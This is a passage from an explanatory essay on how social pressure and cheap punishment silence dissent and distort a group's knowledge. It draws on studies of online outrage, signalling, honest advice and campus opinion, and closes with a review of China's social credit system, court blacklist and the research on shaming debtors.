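The experiments used small groups of students, and a bad grade from a stranger is a very mild sanction. The effect also seems to need some uncertainty. When the majority praised the vinegary wine in a pilot with 18 students, the students disagreed. Still, two different tasks produced the same pattern, and something similar may have happened in the analyst's office. Seven of the ten people at the table doubted the product, so some of those who called her colleague negative probably agreed with him.

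### Why online shaming grows

A person who enforces a norm may earn the boss's approval in an office, or likes and shares within minutes on social media. For *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, published in 2021, William Brady and colleagues used software to identify outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Users whose outraged tweets received more likes and shares than usual tended to express more outrage afterwards.

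Doubling this feedback predicted only about a 2 to 3 per cent increase in outrage the next day. News that makes everyone angry could also raise both outrage and likes, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 240 participants in all. Participants who were rewarded for outrage learned to choose it more often. Users also copied what was normal in their own networks. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, they relied less on likes when deciding what to post.

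Each of the many people who join a pile-on may intend only a mild rebuke. In *The Paradox of Viral Outrage* (2018), Takuya Sawaoka and Benoît Monin examined how observers judge someone who joins in. Across six studies, 3,377 participants saw a racist, sexist or unpatriotic post with angry replies, and gave their impression of one of the people who had replied. They thought worse of that person when many others had replied in the same way, even though the reply was identical. The pile-on made participants feel sorrier for the original offender, and a comment that would have looked admirable on its own looked like bullying.

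This ought to discourage people from joining a large pile-on. But the first few critics can't know how many will follow, and the target has already read the replies by the time observers feel sympathy. Observers who sympathise may also stay quiet, since defending the target could make them targets too.

### The arithmetic of detection and enforcement

By the rule used earlier for the analyst, a speaker stays silent when the probability of punishment times the penalty exceeds the value of speaking. If speaking is worth 10 to her and the penalty is 200, she stays silent once the probability exceeds 5 per cent. At 1 per cent her expected loss is 2, so she speaks, while at 10 per cent it is 20, so she stays silent. Better detection can therefore silence her without a harsher penalty or any change in her opinion, and AI monitoring makes detection cheaper.

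An enforcer makes a similar comparison. Suppose that by punishing one speaker he gains 1, perhaps in likes or in his standing with the boss, and loses 3 in time and expected retaliation. He would end up 2 worse off, so he doesn't do it. If the loss falls to 0.01, he comes out 0.99 ahead each time. If he can bear total losses of 300, the number of people he can punish rises from 100 to 30,000. Software that writes the accusations saves him time. To reduce his losses this far, it would also have to protect him from retaliation, for instance by hiding who he is.

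The enforcers impose the penalty that the speaker weighs, so her calculation depends on theirs. Suppose 1,000 people would see her remark if anyone noticed it. Punishing her is worth 5 to each of ten zealots and 1 to each of the other 990. Each act of punishment lowers her payoff by 0.2.

| Cost of each act to the enforcer | Who punishes | Total penalty | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 10% |
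|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The ten zealots | 2 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | All 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 20 |

She values speaking at 10, so she stays silent only in the bottom right-hand case. Better detection alone would not silence her, because being caught by ten zealots does her only 2 units of harm. Making punishment easier would not silence her on its own either, as long as people rarely notice her. The numbers are invented, and real harms don't add up so neatly. The hundredth insult probably hurts less than the first, while a single message to an employer can do more harm than all the insults together. Many people would also give more weight to a small chance of ruin than its expected harm suggests.

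When punishing takes almost no effort, a group hardly needs metanorms, because people gain almost nothing by looking away, whereas Axelrod's players saved 2 points. In the formula of Centola and colleagues, a sceptic with two enforcers among his eight neighbours has about a one in three chance of becoming an enforcer himself. If enforcement took almost no effort, his chance would double to about two in three. But the same change would make it easier for sceptics who had not given in to press their neighbours to defy the norm. The advantage goes to whichever side uses punishment first or more widely.

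### Does cheap punishment still work?

Punishment that takes no effort might lose much of its force, because it no longer shows that anyone cares. A neighbour who crosses the street to avoid Ruth, the campaigner for the homeless shelter, has gone to some trouble over her opinion. But Ruth can learn very little about what a thousand people think from a thousand identical messages that one person sent in a minute.

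*Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* (Jillian Jordan, Moshe Hoffman, Paul Bloom and David Rand, 2016) argues that punishing selfish people costs trustworthy individuals less, on balance, than it costs others, so punishing can be evidence of good character. If a reputation for trustworthiness is worth 2, and punishing costs a trustworthy person 1 and an untrustworthy person 3, only trustworthy people will punish, and observers can rely on the signal. If the cost falls to 0.01 for both, everyone will punish, and observers can no longer use punishment to tell who is trustworthy.

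In their experiments, a player could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money with a third person. Another player then decided how much money to entrust to the potential punisher. Players entrusted more to punishers than to non-punishers, and punishers did return more of the money. When players could also help the victim directly, punishment became a weaker signal. Observers seem to discount punishment when they have better evidence of someone's character.

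People can also suspect the punisher's motives. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) gave 509 Americans a story about six new students discussing whether their college should ban alcohol. The first five to speak oppose a ban. An administrator then accidentally reveals the last student's confidential form, which supports one. Two of the six forms supported a ban, so one of the first five is hiding the same view, and the exposed student hints that he knows who it is. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was that a particular student had secretly supported the ban.

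| What that student did next | Average suspicion |
|---|---|
| Condemned the exposed student's opinion when asked to assess everyone's | 4.62 |
| Called all the opinions equally valid when asked | 6.74 |
| Condemned the exposed student's opinion without being asked | 6.02 |
| Said nothing and was not asked | 4.77 |

People who volunteered a condemnation looked as if they had something to hide. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan conclude that groups may often enforce their norms too little, since people who keep quiet can claim not to have noticed the offence. Their paper begins with a memory of China's Cultural Revolution, when Maoists dismissed members of an official advisory body as "radishes", red on the outside and white inside, even though the members said they supported the party.

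This protection disappears when people are asked to judge the dissenter. The students in Willer and colleagues' experiments had to grade everyone and lost nothing by condemning the dissenter, yet observers in the third experiment still took such a condemnation as a sign of sincerity. An employer whose software asked all staff to rate a colleague's remark would put them in the same position. Condemning the remark would look normal. Declining to do so would look like agreement with it, and would be harder to excuse the easier it was to condemn.

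The objection also depends on people knowing that the punishment took little effort. If Ruth can't tell forty fake accounts from forty furious neighbours, she will assume the fake accounts are as angry as real people. Once such accounts are common, she may begin to doubt her real neighbours too, which would weaken everyone who punishes dissent with words.

Even a large discount might not protect a speaker. In the example with 1,000 enforcers and a 10 per cent chance of being noticed, the penalty would have to fall from 200 to below 100 before she spoke, so each act would have to lose more than half its force. That is plausible for insults, which hurt largely because of what they seem to reveal about other people's feelings, but much less plausible for a lost job. An employer may know that each of a thousand complaints took one click and still dismiss her to make them stop.

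## What silence does to a group's knowledge

The analyst's silence protects her job, but it leaves her colleagues with a false picture of the product. Nobody has lied to them.

Pressure on what people say can come to control what they believe in three ways: people keep evidence to themselves, listeners stop trusting what others say, and newcomers never hear the stigmatized argument. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others. For example, an anonymous suggestion box would let an analyst share figures she had withheld, but it would not help if nobody had dared to collect them.

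### Evidence that nobody shares

Suppose ten surgeons have each tried a new operation that their head of department is proud of. Before they start, the new operation is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one. Each surgeon has a 6 in 7 chance of seeing good results if it is better, and a 3 in 7 chance if it is worse. A report of good results is therefore twice as likely if the operation is better, and a report of bad results is four times as likely if it is worse. Six surgeons see good results and four see bad ones.

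Under Bayes' rule, each report multiplies or divides the odds that the operation is better. Six good reports each double the odds, which makes them 64 to 1. Four bad reports each divide the odds by 4, which divides them by 256 in all. With all ten reports, the odds are 64 to 256, so there is a 20 per cent chance that the operation is better. But the four surgeons with bad results say nothing, because they don't want colleagues to call them disloyal.

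| What the listener hears and assumes | Odds that the operation is better | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten reports | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Six good reports, ignoring the four silences | 64 to 1 | 98% |
| Six good reports, knowing that only bad results keep a surgeon quiet | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Six good reports, knowing that half of the surgeons with good results keep quiet too | 18 to 1 | 95% |

A listener who ignores the silence becomes almost certain of the wrong conclusion, although every statement she heard was true. If she knows that only bad results keep surgeons quiet, she can learn as much from each silence as from a bad report. But surgeons also keep quiet because they are busy or shy. If half the surgeons with good results also say nothing, silence is only slightly more likely when the operation is worse, and she remains 95 per cent confident in the operation.

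Silence reverses the conclusion here because a bad report changes the odds more than a good one does. If each kind had changed the odds by a factor of two, the ten reports together would have given an 80 per cent chance that the operation was better, and silence would only have made the listener overconfident.

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure* (2022) that people should be less confident in a claim when they know about social pressure against sharing evidence that contradicts it. The evidence in circulation is then probably one-sided, which gives them a reason to doubt the claim even if they can't name a single missing fact. How much they should doubt it is harder to say, as the surgeons' example shows. People also ridicule some claims because they are false. Mockery of flat-earthers is no reason to doubt that the Earth is round, since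 pilots and surveyors rely on its shape every day and would notice a mistake.

Pressure can also stop people from gathering evidence. The economist Glenn Loury argues in *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994) that if listeners punish whoever reports an unwelcome fact, researchers will avoid questions that might have unwelcome answers. His example is the sociologist James Coleman, who found that city-wide busing to desegregate American schools caused white families to leave. In 1976, the president and other prominent members of the American Sociological Association tried to censure him. When he presented his work at the association's meeting, posters with his name and Nazi swastikas covered the wall behind him. Loury writes that Coleman was right, and that governments had built far-reaching policies on the assumption that he was wrong. Coleman published anyway, so the greater loss may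 be the research that others would have done if the posters had not deterred them.

### Why listeners discount what they hear

Some people do speak, but their listeners may treat what they say as evidence about the speaker and ignore the argument. Loury explains why this can be a reasonable thing to do:

1. The people most faithful to a community's values are mostly also those who most want to stay in good standing.
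2. The community excludes people who speak in ways that offend its values.
3. So when someone speaks offensively, a listener who knows nothing else about him has reason to think him less faithful to those values.

Silence can reinforce itself. Suppose 120 people doubt one of a community's policies, and 100 of them share the community's values while 20 don't. If all of them speak, one critic in six doesn't share those values. If 90 of the 100 stay silent for fear of being mistaken for outsiders, the proportion rises to two in three. Listeners who assume that a critic is an outsider are then usually right, which gives the remaining ten a stronger reason to keep quiet.

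Loury thinks this happened in the 1980s, when American students pressed universities to sell shares in companies doing business in South Africa. Some university presidents opposed apartheid but doubted that selling would help. He suggests that the presidents most committed to fighting racism were also the most afraid of seeming to obstruct that fight, and gave in early. Resistance then became a fairly accurate sign of indifference to the cause, and campuses never properly debated whether the policy would work. His account is plausible, but he has no tally of the presidents' private beliefs, and he names several liberals who openly opposed the policy.

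The first premise is the weakest. Loury acknowledges that people sometimes criticise a group because they care about it more than others do, even when they suffer greatly for it. Where such people are common, offensive speech may be a sign of loyalty. But critics can't prove their loyalty by declaring it. Loury points out that listeners now mostly take "Some of my best friends are..." as a warning that a bigoted remark is coming.

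### The honest adviser

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) presents a mathematical model in which an honest adviser hides the truth even though she isn't vain and wants exactly what her listener wants. In one example, a personnel officer is dividing a salary budget between a man and a woman and wants to give more to whichever is more productive. The supervisor advising her may be honest, or he may be a sexist who wants the man to be paid more regardless of productivity.

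Suppose each employee is equally likely to be the more productive one, and the supervisor's impression is right three times in four. The officer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the supervisor is honest. For now, assume that an honest supervisor reports his impression and a sexist one always recommends the man. The officer later finds out who was more productive and revises her view of the supervisor.

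| Recommendation | More productive employee | Probability that the supervisor is honest |
|---|---|---|
| The woman | Either | 100% |
| The man | The man | 43% |
| The man | The woman | 20% |

Recommending the man lowers the supervisor's reputation even when the recommendation turns out to be right. When the man is more productive, an honest supervisor recommends him three times in four and a sexist one always does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the supervisor is honest is therefore 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 1), or 43 per cent.

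The honest supervisor wants the officer to make good decisions next year as well as today, but she will discount his later advice if she thinks he is sexist. If he cares enough about those later decisions, he will recommend the woman even when he believes the man is more productive. The officer can work this out too. Morris proves that when the future matters enough, the advice conveys no information in equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The officer then learns nothing even when the supervisor sincerely thinks the woman is better. She isn't deceived, because she knows his advice is worthless, but she still doesn't know whom to pay more.

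The result depends on two assumptions that often fail. One is that everyone fears bias in the same direction. If some supervisors might favour women and others men, honest advice is still possible, at least in the simple version with two possible messages. The other is that the supervisor can't prove what he knows. If he could hand over sales records, fear for his reputation would push him to tell the truth. For the same reason, the analyst can report her figures more safely than her hunches, provided that somebody will look at them.

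Morris also notes that the total loss of information is guaranteed only when today's decision matters little compared with later ones. This is somewhat reassuring about any single decision, but an organisation makes many small ones.

### What students' public answers reveal

A listener may be able to correct for social pressure. If every student overstated agreement with a popular view by one point on a ten-point scale, anyone who knew this could subtract the point. People read letters of recommendation this way, treating faint praise as criticism. But if some students add three points and others none, a 7 could be an honest 7 or an inflated 4, and no single correction works for both. *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (Braghieri, 2024) tested how much information such distortions destroy.

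He surveyed 1,699 students at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses between 2019 and 2023. They rated their agreement, from 0 to 10, with statements about sensitive subjects such as Confederate statues, reparations for slavery and illegal immigration. He promised a random half of them anonymity. He told the other half that about 200 students in the next phase would see their individual answers, and the San Diego students in this group also saw their own names on the screen.

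The average shift was small. Across the eight sensitive statements used in every round of the survey, public answers were about 0.13 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. For individual statements, the shift ranged from 0.11 to 0.33 points out of 10. It was close to zero for less sensitive subjects such as import tariffs and school uniforms. An earlier draft, Braghieri (2021), reported a shift of 0.24 standard deviations based on the first round alone.

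The loss of information was much larger than the average shift in answers. Braghieri measured how well the answers predicted facts about the students, including their demographic characteristics and how much they gave to a related charity. He used mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary from Braghieri's university, that public answers were 30 to 50 per cent less informative than private ones by this measure. Independents and Republicans shifted their answers more than Democrats did, so the groups sounded more alike in public than they were. This helps explain how a small average shift could hide so much information. The percentages are relative, however, so the absolute loss may be small if the private answers were not very informative either.

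Braghieri then asked 656 other students to guess their peers' views. Unless he drew their attention to social pressure, they tended to take public answers as sincere. Listeners therefore lose information in two ways. The answers reveal less, and listeners don't make the corrections for social pressure that a careful analyst could.

The experiment measured opinions rather than evidence and took place on two left-leaning campuses. Elsewhere, the pressure may push in the opposite direction. Loury gives the example of a Cuban exile community in Florida, where anyone who suggests studying normal relations with Cuba loses his good standing.

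### Arguments that the next generation never meets

Mill thought that silencing an opinion robs "posterity as well as the existing generation". His argument in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* covers every possibility:

- If the silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake.
- If it is partly true, they lose something that the accepted view lacks, and accepted views are seldom the whole truth.
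- If it is false, they lose their understanding of why the accepted view is true, which becomes "a dead dogma, not a living truth".

Mill argued that people cannot be sure in advance which of these cases applies without assuming they are infallible. One objection is that people constantly have to act on their beliefs, and do so without thinking themselves infallible. Mill replied that trusting an opinion because it has survived every challenge is very different from trusting it in order to prevent a challenge. His argument establishes that silence always does some harm, but not that the harm always outweighs the benefit.

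*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* applies the point about infallibility to AI systems that remove misinformation. A system's designers can't know that the removed claims are false unless they know that the system reliably identifies false claims, and they can't know that unless they know the removed claims are false. They can break this circle by checking a sample of the claims, but they can check only a very small one. Public argument would reveal more of the system's mistakes, but the system removes some of that argument.

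Mill distinguished social stigma from persecution. Stigma "kills no one, roots out no opinions", he wrote, but it makes people disguise their opinions or give up spreading them. Unpopular ideas then survive among a few thinkers without reaching anyone else. He rejected the belief that truth always wins. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and was put down each time. He thought the only advantage of a true opinion is that people are likely to keep rediscovering it until one rediscovery comes at a favourable moment.

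In an office, this can take a few years. Whoever replaces the analyst will inherit reports that omit her figures, and may never learn that anyone doubted the product. People who remember the doubts may also change their minds. *Acceptable Discourse* (Golman, 2021) presents a model in which norms about what people may say come to influence their private opinions and factual beliefs, through persuasion and motivated reasoning.

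Mill's claim about false opinions is the weakest part of his case. People can understand why a belief is true even if nobody disputes it. Medical students can learn why doctors abandoned bloodletting, though none of their teachers recommends it. Mill accepted that the number of undisputed truths would grow, and wanted teachers to make up for the lack of opponents by arguing the other side themselves. If teachers do this, students lose little when everyone who holds a false view stops voicing it.

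### What reputation protects

A group in which nobody's reputation ever suffered would probably know less. Suppose one of the ten surgeons invents his good results. If his colleagues can't hold this against him, they have to check every report themselves or trust none of them, and the surgeons who counted carefully get no credit. According to the publisher's description of *Self-Censorship* (2025), Loury accepts that compulsive liars should face social sanctions. In his 1994 paper, he also defends asking what sort of person is speaking. Listeners need some protection against manipulation, and they accept unwelcome facts more readily from someone whose aims they share.

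Morris's model includes two such benefits. A biased adviser sometimes tells the truth to protect her reputation, which he calls the discipline effect. The listener may also find out which advisers are biased, which he calls the sorting effect. The loss of honest advice counts against these benefits, and any of the three effects can outweigh the others, depending on the model's parameters. As long as honest advisers still tell the truth, the listener gains from tracking reputations.

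Social pressure can also bring people into a discussion. If a colleague mocks a deaf surgeon whenever she speaks, she may stop reporting her results, and the hospital will lose them just as it lost those of the four who feared for their reputations. If others disapprove of the mockery, it becomes easier for her to speak and harder for him to mock her. Loury observes that one woman at a table of men can change the discussion without saying a word, because the men apply stricter rules in her presence. He describes this as narrowing what people can legitimately say, but the stricter rules may also make it possible for her to contribute. *Self-Censorship and Associational Life in the Liberal Academy* traces self-censorship partly to civility and finds both good and bad effects on academic discussion. Braghieri measured only the losses and acknowledged that a full account would have to include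 the gains.

Turner (2024), in *Epistemic Coercion*, argues that coercion is a permanent part of science. Journals reject articles, funders refuse grants and departments decline to hire, which controls what other scientists see and think about. Turner accepts that science may need to exclude incompetent people and unreasonable objections to make progress, and that peer review may be a suitable way to do it. But he warns that silencing people is much easier than changing their minds and can eventually have a similar effect. Scientists judge an idea partly by whether their colleagues take it seriously, so a false appearance of agreement can win over people whom arguments have not persuaded. Turner believes that authorities abused this power during the Covid-19 pandemic, though he gives few details.

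His definition of coercion covers both a journal rejecting a paper for an arithmetic mistake and a colleague threatening its author, so a scientist who dislikes both can't use the definition to decide which to oppose.

### Useful disapproval and harmful stigma

Disapproval is most likely to improve a group's knowledge when it responds to evidence and conduct, its target can reply, and it ends once the reason for it is gone. Harmful stigma usually lacks at least one of these features, though hard cases show that each must be applied with some care.

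Mill ended his chapter by arguing that people should condemn dishonesty, malice and intolerance in argument, whichever side they find them on, and should never infer these vices from the side a person takes. Severe criticism can meet this standard. Econlib gives the example of Friedrich Hayek, who thought central economic planning disastrous but wrote that its advocates' sincerity was above suspicion.

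In November 1988, Philipp Jenninger, president of the West German parliament, gave a speech to mark fifty years since Kristallnacht, when Nazis attacked Jews across Germany. He condemned the violence, and he also described, in a matter-of-fact voice, how ordinary Germans had admired Hitler's successes and thought that Jews deserved to be put in their place. Some listeners walked out, and he had to resign. According to Loury, nobody accused him of antisemitism, and almost every reviewer concluded that he had said nothing untrue.

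Jenninger seems to have been punished at least partly for the content of his speech. His critics could reply that they were judging his conduct, because he had voiced Nazi attitudes at a memorial without clearly marking them as other people's. But Michael Fürst, the deputy chairman of the Jewish Council in Germany, had not done that, and he also had to resign after he welcomed the speech's clarity about how much support Hitler had enjoyed.

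In Morris's model, even a personnel officer who follows the evidence perfectly and bears nobody any malice can still frighten an honest supervisor into giving useless advice. She would do better to ask for evidence she can check, so that she doesn't have to rely on his character.

Loury describes how, in the early Cold War, anyone who objected to the methods of congressional loyalty investigations risked looking like a communist sympathiser. When people treat a defence as further proof of guilt, the accused lose the chance to correct mistakes, and accusers can say almost anything unchallenged.

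A right of reply can also protect the powerful. Suppose a junior researcher discovers that her supervisor has faked data, and will report it only if he never learns her name. He needs to see the charge and the disputed data to answer, but he may not need to know who noticed the problem. If the case rests on her word alone, he can't answer it properly without knowing who she is. Her institution then has to look for evidence that doesn't depend on her, or choose between giving him a fair hearing and keeping her safe.

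In his 2026 Stanford lecture *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, Loury argues that moral labels tend to stick. People know that a reputation is easier to protect than to repair, so they are most careful at the start of their careers. This caution particularly harms a group that relies on newcomers to notice what everyone else has stopped questioning.

A penalty with a fixed end date would suit some offences badly. The surgeon who invented his results has given his colleagues a good reason to doubt his next report, and that reason doesn't expire after two years. But they can limit their distrust to his research without excluding him socially. If he lets someone else hold his raw data and check his counts, they can use his results again without deciding whether his character has improved. The analyst's colleague, who only questioned a launch, has no similar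 way to regain his standing, because people hold against him a trait that he can't disprove.

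## China's social credit system and public shaming

People on China's court blacklist can usually get off it by paying what they owe, whereas the analyst's colleague can do nothing about being called negative. The blacklist is part of what the Chinese government calls the social credit system. That system has no single national score that ranks every citizen by behaviour and political views, although news reports outside China have often said it does.

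No scoring regime covers the whole of China, according to *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China* (Chen and Grossklags, 2025). *Global AI Ethics* (2019) described social credit as a blanket term for a series of efforts to enforce existing laws. According to the State Council of China, the official guidelines of March 2025 aim at unified rules for all kinds of entities, which is different from one score for each citizen. A report for a commission that advises the US Congress on China (USCC, 2020) found even the word "system" misleading for the records on companies, because the policies behind them were a disjointed mix of national rules, city pilots and agreements with private firms.

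| Part | Whom it covers | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | People and companies that defy court judgments, nationwide | Public naming and limits on travel and spending |
| Regulators' records | Mostly companies | More inspections, loss of public contracts |
| Local scores | Residents of some cities | Mostly small rewards, with penalties in a few places |
| Commercial scores | Customers of firms such as Ant, which runs Sesame Credit | Rentals without a deposit, cheaper loans |

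Most of the official effort goes into companies. Tax, food safety and environmental agencies each rate the firms they regulate, and many cities combine these ratings into one score. Chen and Grossklags found that compliance with the law always carried the most weight, at over 40 per cent. In the city of Changde, firms with the lowest rating can't apply for projects that use government money.

Chen and Grossklags also counted 56 local systems that score individuals, all of which started between 2017 and 2022. Most offer rewards such as cheaper parking or deposit-free library loans, and they often mention no penalty for a low score. Changde gives residents 20 points for donating to charity and deducts 30 for smoking where it is banned. Other counts range from 19 to more than 60, depending on whether researchers include small towns, lists without scores, and schemes without punishments. The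 Wire China (2023) reported that cities had since altered many of their schemes or shut them down.

### A city that scores its residents

Rongcheng, in Shandong province, is the usual example of local scoring. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied in detail a "national model" city of a million people, which they give the pseudonym Meritown. According to SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, every adult in the city starts with 1,000 points. The city's 2019 rulebook has 389 rules, of which 124 reward behaviour and 265 punish it, and it sorts residents into eight levels from AAA to D. Residents at the top get discounts on heating, and those at the bottom face police monitoring.

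The rules treat very different acts as interchangeable. A resident who abuses a family member loses 50 points but can win them back with 300 hours of volunteering. About two thirds of the offences were already against a law or regulation. The others give local officials power over moral and social matters that the law doesn't cover. Officials can also change the rules quickly. During the pandemic, they added a 10-point penalty for not wearing a mask.

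Little of this needs AI. Meritown gets its data from banks and the traffic police, and staff of village and neighbourhood committees report matters such as how people put out their rubbish. Changde's points could be tallied in a spreadsheet. Hangzhou, whose score has over five million registered users, is probably an exception because it has a laboratory for refining its model. The city has not disclosed how the model works.

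### How the court blacklist works

Between 2008 and 2012, more than 70 per cent of people who lost a case in Chinese courts and had a judgment to fulfil evaded or resisted it, according to court figures in Agarwal, Gu and colleagues (*Regional Power*, 2024). In October 2013, the Supreme People's Court started a public list of "dishonest judgment debtors". China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) sets out the rules.

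1. **Listing.** A court lists someone who has failed to fulfil a judgment and has also behaved dishonestly. The person may be able to pay but refuse, hide property, obstruct the court with threats or forged evidence, break its rules on reporting property or limiting spending, or back out of a settlement without good reason. Someone who refuses to pay but has given the court enough security stays off the list.
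2. **Publication.** The court publishes the person's name, sex, age and identity card number, along with what they owe and what they did. Anyone can search the list.
3. **Restrictions.** Listed people can't fly, take the better seats on trains, stay in star-rated hotels, buy property, go on holiday or send their children to expensive private schools. Banks also turn them down for loans.
4. **Removal.** A person who could pay but won't stays on the list until he pays, carries out a settlement, or meets one of several other conditions, such as repeated searches that find nothing to seize. Other kinds of dishonesty bring a two-year listing, which the court can extend by one to three years in serious cases. It can also remove people early if they pay or correct what they did.

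According to court figures from 2018, 12.22 million people were barred from buying plane tickets. *Court blacklist derails debt defaulters* (Cao, 2016) reports that one debtor, named Liang, said she had almost forgotten about her case when she tried to book a flight home and couldn't. An employee of hers paid the court 400,000 yuan the same day, so the travel ban ended a five-year dispute without anyone having to shame her.

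### Screens, ringtones and maps

Courts have also tried to shame debtors directly. Zhang Liyong, then head of the high court in Henan province, said that debtors had to "lose face among their friends", according to Sixth Tone. Shanghai's main railway station showed debtors' details on an electronic screen. In Guangzhou, screens on buses and in commercial buildings displayed 141 defaulters, according to a press report quoted by Marginal Revolution (2017). Courts in Jiangsu, Henan and Sichuan arranged for phone companies to play callers a recorded message saying that the debtor they were ringing was on a blacklist. IBTimes UK's *China Has 8.3M People Who Can't Repay Their Debts* adds that the message urges callers to press the debtor to pay.

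Fortune (2017) reported on a notice requiring local authorities across China to create or improve platforms for exposing defaulters by the end of that year. In January 2019, the high court of Hebei province released a program inside the messaging app WeChat that showed users any listed debtors within 500 metres.

Most passengers who see a person's face on a station screen will never meet him. The altered ringtone reaches his customers, relatives and friends, whose good opinion he is more likely to need, and they are asked to do some of the enforcing.

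### Jaywalkers and a face on a bus

Chinese traffic police have used facial recognition to shame people for jaywalking, a much smaller offence. In 2017, police in cities including Jinan and Shenzhen began photographing pedestrians who crossed against a red light and showing their faces on large roadside screens. Jinan's police reported that jaywalking at one major junction fell from about 200 cases a day to 20. They had no comparison junction, and people may have been avoiding a fine as well as embarrassment. Traffic police ran these displays to enforce traffic rules. The displays are often confused with social credit scores, but *Global AI Ethics* found that social credit evaluations did not include facial recognition data.

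In November 2018, a screen in Ningbo wrongly displayed Dong Mingzhu, the head of the air-conditioner manufacturer Gree, as a jaywalker. The camera at the crossing had photographed her face in an advertisement on the side of a passing bus. The police deleted the picture, apologised and promised to improve the system.

The software identified Dong correctly but misclassified a picture of a person as a person crossing the road, so more accurate face matching would not have prevented the mistake. The system then published the photograph automatically, before anyone had looked at it. Software that searches for forbidden opinions could fail in the same way, by correctly identifying who posted a statement but not detecting that the person was quoting someone else.

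Dong was famous and had an obvious alibi, so the correction spread as widely as the accusation. An unknown pedestrian would have had more trouble convincing the police or the neighbours that there had been a mistake.

### Whether shaming makes people pay

According to official figures reported by China Services Info, defendants complied voluntarily with 57 per cent of judgments in 2017, up from 45 per cent in 2015. The blacklist may have caused this rise, but courts were also improving their searches for hidden property in those years, and no debtors were randomly left off the list for comparison. Even if the blacklist caused the whole rise, the figures don't separate the effect of the shame from that of the travel ban.

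Experiments by private lenders better isolate the effect of shaming, because these lenders can't ban anyone from flying. In *Shaming Microloan Delinquents*, a lender told some loan applicants from 40 Chinese villages that it might write the names of late payers on a blackboard outside its village office. The share of borrowers who fell behind was 18.6 per cent lower than the baseline of 79.5 per cent. The paper attributes this mostly to public shame, and partly to fear that neighbours would stop helping them in hard times. Brusa, Luo and Fang (2019) tested a similar threat on 18,000 people who were already late repaying an online loan. Within 24 hours, a warning that the lender would tell their phone contacts worked as well as cancelling the whole late fee.

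Warnings that respect borrowers' privacy can also reduce defaults. *What If borrowers were Informed about Credit Reporting?* describes two further field experiments in which borrowers were 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points less likely to default if they learned that their record would go to a public credit registry. A registry entry affects future loans without alerting the borrower's friends.

Carrying out the threat had the opposite effect. *Angry Borrowers* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied a Chinese lender whose agents phoned late borrowers' relatives, friends and colleagues on the fourth day after a missed payment. The agents started with the borrowers most likely to repay and had time for only about three quarters of the cases, so the study compared borrowers whose contacts got calls late in the day with similar borrowers whose cases the agents never got to. The default rate was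 5.9 to 14.3 percentage points higher among borrowers whose contacts got a call.

Liao and colleagues think that borrowers were retaliating out of anger. Alternatively, borrowers whose friends already know about the debt may have less reputation left to protect. In Goffman's terms, the call turns them from discreditable to discredited, which weakens the threat of exposure. Liao and colleagues reply that men reacted more strongly than women, although women tend to value privacy more, and that the effect was concentrated in the early months, when few borrowers expected such calls. This evidence favours anger but doesn't rule out the alternative, and both may have contributed. Under either explanation, a credible threat to call a borrower's friends is more useful to the lender than actually calling them.

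Shame may also weaken as it spreads. In *Shame shared is shame halved*, Li, Liao and colleagues (2019) used the partly random way lenders notified borrowers' contacts to estimate the effect of peers' defaults. Each additional peer who defaulted before a borrower had to decide whether to repay raised that borrower's likelihood of defaulting by 41 per cent. This resembles Kuran's thresholds, in which the penalty for dissent shrinks as more people dissent. But a borrower who hears that a friend has defaulted may also learn that the lender can do little about it, which would be influence through belief rather than shame.

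Publishing debtors' names can also affect bystanders. Agarwal and colleagues matched the court lists to the credit card spending of 432,088 people between June 2013 and December 2015. When the number of listed debtors in a court's area rose by one percentage point, other residents spent 10.39 per cent less in the following month. Their spending on necessities did not change, and the effect disappeared within about three months. Residents also applied for fewer credit cards, while banks approved applications as readily as before. People seem to have become warier of debt for a while, but it is impossible to tell from card records whether they feared disgrace or had been reminded that debts can go wrong.

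### Approval, and what people don't know

Chinese citizens mostly say they approve of social credit. For *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019), Kostka surveyed 2,209 people online between February and April 2018. According to MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, 80 per cent approved, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. Kostka found especially strong approval among wealthy, educated, urban and older people. Many respondents saw the systems as protection against fraud and unsafe food, and better-off people also had access to more of the benefits.

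Some respondents may have falsified their preferences. Kostka acknowledged that the authoritarian setting might have inflated approval, but pointed out that half of the respondents approved strongly and that interviews gave the same impression. Many also knew little about the government's role in the systems they approved of. Over 80 per cent used a commercial score, but only 11 per cent of those living in areas with a government pilot knew they were part of one.

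Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested whether learning how the system is used changes support for it. In 2019 they randomly assigned 750 students at three universities to four groups. One group read about the system punishing a drunk driver, another about it punishing a citizen who had criticised the government, and a third about both, while a control group read neither. Reading about the drunk driver did not change support. Learning about the repressive use lowered it by 12 per cent, or about 0.9 points from an average of 7.5 out of 10, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*.

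All four groups answered in the same authoritarian setting, so general caution can't explain the difference between them. But students who had just read that the system punishes critics had a new reason not to criticise it, and some may have hidden their disapproval. The true drop could therefore be larger than 12 per cent. The students came from elite universities, so other people might react differently.

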